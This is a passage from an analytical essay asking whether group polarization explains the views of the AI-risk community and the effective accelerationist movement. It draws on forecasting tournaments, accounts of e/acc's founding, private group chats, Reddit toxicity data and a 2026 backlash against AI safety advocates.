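But most people can't check every step, so they also reason that if so many clever people are worried, the worry probably has some basis. For this reasoning, it does matter how people came to their beliefs. Suppose that a clever person who studies the question is twice as likely to end up worried if the danger is real as if it isn't. One worried person should then double an onlooker's odds that the danger is real. Ten who reached their views independently should double the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024. If nine of them followed the first, all ten should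 only double the odds. And if everyone who wasn't worried has left, the ten who remain would agree whether or not the danger was real, so their agreement should not change the odds.

Real communities lie somewhere between these cases, but people tend to treat them as close to the independent one. Glaeser and Sunstein (2009), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, accept that groups can polarize through rational updating, but think this explanation is often implausible. They call people "Credulous Bayesians", who adjust too little for the peculiarities of the setting where they hear others' opinions.

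Some philosophers are more forgiving of polarization. Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that it can occur without any individual being irrational, although the echo chambers it helps to create often harm the group's reasoning. Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, holds that even people who realise they are in a polarizing situation need not always become less confident. This seems right for a member who has worked through the arguments and searched for missing objections, but wrong for one whose confidence rests mostly on the fact that everyone they respect agrees.

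### Why a rising average proves little

Reports that the community is growing more alarmed are common. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, described its voices as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss". A group's average level of alarm can rise for several reasons, so such reports do not establish that group polarization is the cause.

A group's average P(doom) can rise without group polarization. Suppose five people have estimates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%, which average 30%. If the two with the lowest estimates get tired of the conversation and leave, the average of the other three is 45%, though nobody has changed their mind. Leiter Reports (2015), a philosophy blog, suggested that the internet greatly amplifies the effect of such departures. The average would also reach 45% if all five stayed, saw an alarming new AI system, and each raised their estimate by 15 percentage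 points.

How extreme the AI-risk community looks also depends on whom an observer counts as part of it. *AI discourse analyzed* used AI to sort about 740 influential accounts by their views and found five main groups, two of which were the "High P(doom)ers" and the "Pragmatic Safety Establishment". Anyone who takes the first to represent the whole community will find it more extreme than someone who includes both.

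The law may also imply that discussion should lower these estimates. Sunstein and Hastie expected a group that thinks an outcome less likely than not to become more confident that it won't happen. Our five people average 30%, and only one thinks doom more likely than not. A critic who expects discussion to make the group more worried has to apply the law to a different question, such as whether society worries too little about AI, on which all five might well lean the same way.

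### Forecasters who talked to their opponents

The closest thing to a test is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later joined mixed teams. After months of discussion, the two sides still disagreed. The median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2100 a final probability of 0.38%, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

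The tournament's second stage resembles enclave deliberation, though team members shared a type of expertise and not necessarily a view. The most useful test of Sunstein's law would compare each person's forecasts before and after that stage. The tournament's best-known result, the lasting gap between the two sides, is about persuasion between them.

The institute followed it in April and May 2023 with a smaller project that selected people for their views. Eleven participants were "concerned" about AI, all of them experts recommended by effective altruists or by staff of the funder, Open Philanthropy. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median sceptic spent 80.

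| Group | Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Both medians moved slightly towards the other side, but the concerned group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Even the concerned group's five-point fall was partly due to events outside the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and ordinary people had begun to take the danger more seriously after GPT-4 was released.

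The project's results are some evidence against the simplest version of the argument-pool charge. If the concerned participants held high estimates because they had never met good objections, eight weeks with capable sceptics should have lowered those estimates a good deal. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and hardly anyone was persuaded. Trapped priors would explain this, but so would both sides having already considered the main arguments. The project had 22 participants and no group that talked only among themselves, so it can't show how the participants originally formed their views.

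One finding may reflect social influence. For both groups, one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. The institute thought this was probably because trusted peers would have moved for good reasons, but deference to the group could also explain it.

The size of the disagreement also depended on the question. When asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. The two groups disagreed most about how soon AI would far surpass people and how well society would respond. Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern among podcast guests, who disagreed about extinction mainly because they had different forecasts and different views of cause and effect. They seldom disagreed about current facts.

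When the institute checked the shorter-term forecasts that had come due by 2025, it found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Both forecasts were far too low, but the bolder one was closer. This gives critics one reason not to treat the community's distance from ordinary opinion as a sign of error. It doesn't confirm anyone's P(doom), because someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve can still be wrong about whether it will kill us.

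## The case against the accelerationists, and their replies

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose supporters want the fastest possible technological progress, above all in AI. Its critics describe a closed circle whose members have talked themselves into an extreme position. Critics of the AI-risk community make much the same charge, and both groups of critics rarely mention Sunstein. The critics of e/acc have even less data, because nobody has run a forecasting project with accelerationists, but the movement's founders have been unusually open about how it began.

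### A joke label and a common enemy

During the Covid pandemic, a few people began meeting late at night on Twitter Spaces, a service for live audio conversations. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, many of them worked for big technology companies, found their employers timid, and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. In May 2022 one of them, "Beff Jezos", announced effective accelerationism in a tweet. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

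Verdon and another founder, known only as "bayeslord", discussed the group's origins in an early Twitter Space with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In the rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalls that the group "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "bonded over that". Bayeslord remembers between five and twenty people talking at three or four in the morning.

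These conversations met several of the conditions on the checklist. The participants already agreed about AI, and they had a rival group they called "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists). Supporters put "e/acc" in their display names, so readers were reminded of the author's group with every post. This combination of pseudonyms and a visible group label is close to the condition that polarized students most in Russell Spears's experiment.

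In an informal Twitter poll about their politics, effective accelerationists split roughly evenly between left and right. The law of group polarization therefore gives no reason to expect that talking to each other would move them left or right, but it does predict that they would become keener on acceleration.

The founders also heard few good objections. Bayeslord said they had unintentionally kept their ideas hard to pin down because they were too busy to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals". He thought this had helped the movement survive by giving critics less to attack, but it also made errors harder for critics to correct. In the same conversation, Andreessen said they were all "in violent agreement" and suggested looking for something to disagree about. Two speakers soon disagreed about how much recent technology had achieved, but not about whether to speed up.

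The founders say, though, that e/acc spread mostly by attracting people who already agreed with it. Bayeslord said that the beliefs "were already there in a lot of people" and only lacked a name. If so, group polarization explains little of the movement's growth, but it may still have affected the founders. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) presented their founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, as quick notes that followed "several of our public and private conversations". Discussion therefore helped to form the doctrine, but nobody recorded what each of them had thought beforehand.

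The rivalry affected how supporters interpreted the news. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and one young entrepreneur called it the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". But Dodds's article *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* cites someone familiar with the board's thinking, who said that existential risk had played little part and that the board mainly feared Altman was escaping its oversight. Plenty of people outside the movement made the same guess as the accelerationists, as Dodds points out, so talking only to each other may not explain the accelerationists' mistake.

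### Andreessen's list of enemies

Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as largely concerned with "bashing Andreessen's ideological opponents". One section begins "We have enemies." Andreessen wrote that the enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, but he also described the people who held those ideas as "captured" and full of resentment. The names he listed for these ideas include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management".

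The list is so broad that many people who like technology would find something they believe in on it. An engineer who wants rapid progress in AI and also believes in risk management holds, by this standard, one of the enemy's ideas. If the self-categorization account is right, the engineer has a reason to drop that belief to distance themselves from the group's rivals, even without hearing an argument against it.

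The manifesto could push readers towards the extreme in this way, but there is no evidence that it did. Andreessen also wrote that techno-optimists could be left-wing or right-wing, and he invited everyone to join.

Judging by a crude comparison of his public statements over time, his attachment to the group seems to have grown more than his enthusiasm for speed. In the early 2023 conversation, he wasn't sure that he was "a full effective accelerationist". By October he was listing Verdon's and bayeslord's accounts among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. But he had already said in the first conversation that society needed to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible", which left him little room to become more extreme.

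### The group chats

*The group chats that changed America* (Smith, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor, is the most detailed account of accelerationists talking in private. Ben Smith spoke to about 20 participants in a network of chats centered on Andreessen. The network began to grow quickly in spring 2020 with groups for Silicon Valley executives, who rarely mentioned Donald Trump.

That summer, Andreessen joined a politically mixed group called "Everything Is Fine". It included liberal writers who had signed an open letter in Harper's magazine and the conservative activist Chris Rufo. In July 2021 two of its members, Kmele Foster and Thomas Chatterton Williams, co-wrote an article in the New York Times against new laws restricting the teaching of "critical race theory". The conservatives saw this as a betrayal, Andreessen attacked Williams personally, and the group, then about a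 year old, broke up.

In May 2022, the month of Verdon's tweet, Andreessen asked Richard Hanania, a conservative academic, to set up a new chat for "smart right-wing people." Hanania gathered eight or ten people and later added the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. "Marc radicalized over time," Hanania recalled. Hanania argued with the others about Trump's false claims of election fraud and felt that they didn't want to hear his arguments. He came to see the chat as a "vehicle for groupthink" and left in June 2023.

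This looks a lot like Sunstein's law. A mixed group broke up, a like-minded one replaced it, its best-known member reportedly became more extreme, and a dissenter left. But a friend of Andreessen's told Smith that Hanania was the one whose views had changed. When two people come to disagree, each may feel that the other changed, and the messages that could settle the question have disappeared. Signal, the app they used, kept little more than the group's joke names, such as "Biden 2024 Reelect Committee".

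Even if Hanania is right, there are other explanations. Andreessen asked for right-wing company, so he had probably begun moving right before the chat existed. Rufo told Smith that he saw the earlier chats as a chance "to radicalize tech elites". A determined campaigner can persuade people without group polarization, though this is easier if they already lean his way. Another participant said that writers in the chats "were bending toward the billionaires", which suggests deference to rich members more than rivalry among equals.

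The chats are also weak evidence about views on AI. Some of the early groups discussed AI, but the quarrels Smith describes were about race, elections, China and trade. A person can become a stronger supporter of Trump without changing their mind about how fast to build AI.

In 2025 the coalition split over Trump's tariffs. Sunstein had guessed that groups stop polarizing when there is an outside shock, and the tariffs seem to have been one. By then many of these people were in Chatham House, a group of about 300 that the entrepreneur Erik Torenberg had founded for debate between left and right. The investor David Sacks complained that its loudest members were now irrationally hostile to Trump, and asked Torenberg for a new group "with just smart people". Carlson and two others left. Trump's supporters were now the ones leaving, and if enough of them left, the group would become more critical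 of him without anyone changing their mind.

The participants' main defence is that they moved to private chats because they could not speak freely in public. Torenberg said that people in 2020 felt there was "a monoculture on social media" and wanted a place where they could see they were not alone. Andreessen compared the chats to samizdat, the banned writing that Soviet dissidents passed around by hand, and said that without censorship the conversations would have happened in public.

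Sunstein's defence of enclave deliberation gives this some support, though he was thinking of people with low status. Billionaires hardly fit that description, but they can still be outnumbered on social media. The defence also suggests another reading of Hanania's story. If Andreessen had been hiding his views, he may have become franker in the chat rather than more extreme. Verdon describes something between the two in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, where he says he hadn't realised how much he was restricting his own thoughts until he opened an anonymous account.

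But a good reason for starting a private group doesn't protect its members from polarizing. Williams, who had been in one of the chats, worried that outsiders would think "everyone was arriving at conclusions independently", when in fact a small group had been talking to each other. Outsiders who counted each member as a separate witness would give the group's agreement too much weight, just as they would with agreement within the AI-risk community.

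### Hostility on Reddit

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected a much larger sample of 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from November 2022 to June 2026. Twenty-one communities existed to support, oppose or argue about AI, and four were for general discussion of it. After removing deleted and very short posts, they used a language model to label the rest as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be likely to drive people out of a discussion.

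In the communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The rate was 35.6% in pro-AI communities and 29.1% in anti-AI communities. This gap doesn't show that AI's supporters are ruder, because it was not statistically significant when each community counted as one observation, and a single forum devoted to defending AI art supplied about 94% of the pro-AI posts.

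These figures measure hostility, which is a feature of political polarization, and don't show whether anyone's opinion shifted. Someone can call their opponents fools while wanting only modest changes to AI policy. Zhang and colleagues did not follow the same people over time or measure how strongly they supported or opposed AI. The toxicity rate rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then levelled off, but the communities were growing quickly, so the rise may have come from angrier newcomers.

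The two communities where supporters and opponents of AI argued with each other had a rate of hostility of 24.7%, still more than five times that of the general forums, so hostility evidently doesn't require a like-minded group. The study also provides little evidence about e/acc or the AI-risk community in particular, since many of the largest forums were mainly about art and AI-generated "slop".

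### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, posted a warning about AI that reached a very large audience. Attacks on AI safety advocates surged almost immediately. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability laws made regulation unnecessary.

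Johnston concluded that much of the backlash came from overlapping accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. Among them was Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund the campaign against regulation. He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as hype. Johnston sympathises with the safety advocates and describes their opponents' motives as "less-than-pure", though he concedes that well-funded groups also promote the case for AI risk.

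If Johnston is right about the industry's role, this part of the backlash is poor evidence for group polarization. People can repeat a campaign's message without having changed their minds, or even without believing it. The speed of the surge also fits a reaction to Coxon better than a gradual shift through discussion. Because Johnston searched for particular attacks, his collection can show when those attacks became common, but not how critics of AI safety in general formed their views.

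The campaign could still contribute to polarization later, because it gives people who already distrust safety advocates many arguments for one side and keeps reminding them who their opponents are.

### Deliberate exaggeration

The accelerationists' most direct reply is that they are one-sided on purpose. Verdon told Fridman that around the end of 2021 social media algorithms were spreading pessimism about technology, and that he felt a responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism". The investor Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, likewise calls e/acc a "cultural counterforce". On this view, critics who complain that e/acc leaves out the risks have misunderstood its purpose, because other people were already talking about those risks.

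Some supporters say they like the rhetoric more than they believe it. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the blogger Noah Smith welcomed the manifesto's "uncompromising blast" as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s, but disagreed with a couple of its points. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes its writer as "more moderate in practice". If many supporters are like this, an outsider who judges the movement by its slogans will overestimate how extreme its members' private views are, and the law concerns those private views.

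This strategy risks misleading newcomers, however, who can't easily tell which claims are exaggerated and may take them all at face value. The exaggerators may also persuade themselves. Brauer and colleagues found that people who repeatedly stated their view became more extreme, although their subjects were stating real opinions, not joking. And exaggeration only balances the discussion for people who also hear the other side, which someone who follows mostly e/acc accounts rarely does, whatever the rest of society thinks.

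Supporters also reply that e/acc is too loose to have a party line. Verdon conceded that his first announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and hoped to find allies in e/acc, told Dodds that it didn't seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations. One AI engineer embraced e/acc because he thought building AI served "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe", while an investor wanted only to solve present problems with more technology. The founders have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare.

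This variety is real, but it may not prevent polarization. The members disagree mostly about why to accelerate, and the law requires only that they agree that they should. People who reach the same conclusion for different reasons have more new arguments to give each other than people who share a doctrine. Verdon says healthy systems need variety of thought, and if his movement followed that advice it would welcome serious critics, but he has repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult".

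### The moderate alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a technology enthusiast who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, did take the other side's worries seriously. In November 2023 he responded to Andreessen's manifesto with an essay proposing "d/acc". The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralized" and "democratic". Buterin wanted to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as better vaccines and more secure software. He agreed that technology had done enormous good, but thought AI was different enough from earlier inventions to deserve special caution.

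Buterin's essay shows that someone can share the accelerationists' optimism, know the arguments about AI risk, and settle on a position between the two camps. It isn't evidence that e/acc became more moderate, because he wasn't one of its founders and was offering an alternative. If the more cautious members of e/acc start calling themselves d/acc and talk mainly to each other, those who keep the old name will be more extreme on average and will hear fewer objections. But if the two groups keep arguing, e/acc's members could hear criticism from people they can't easily dismiss as enemies of technology.
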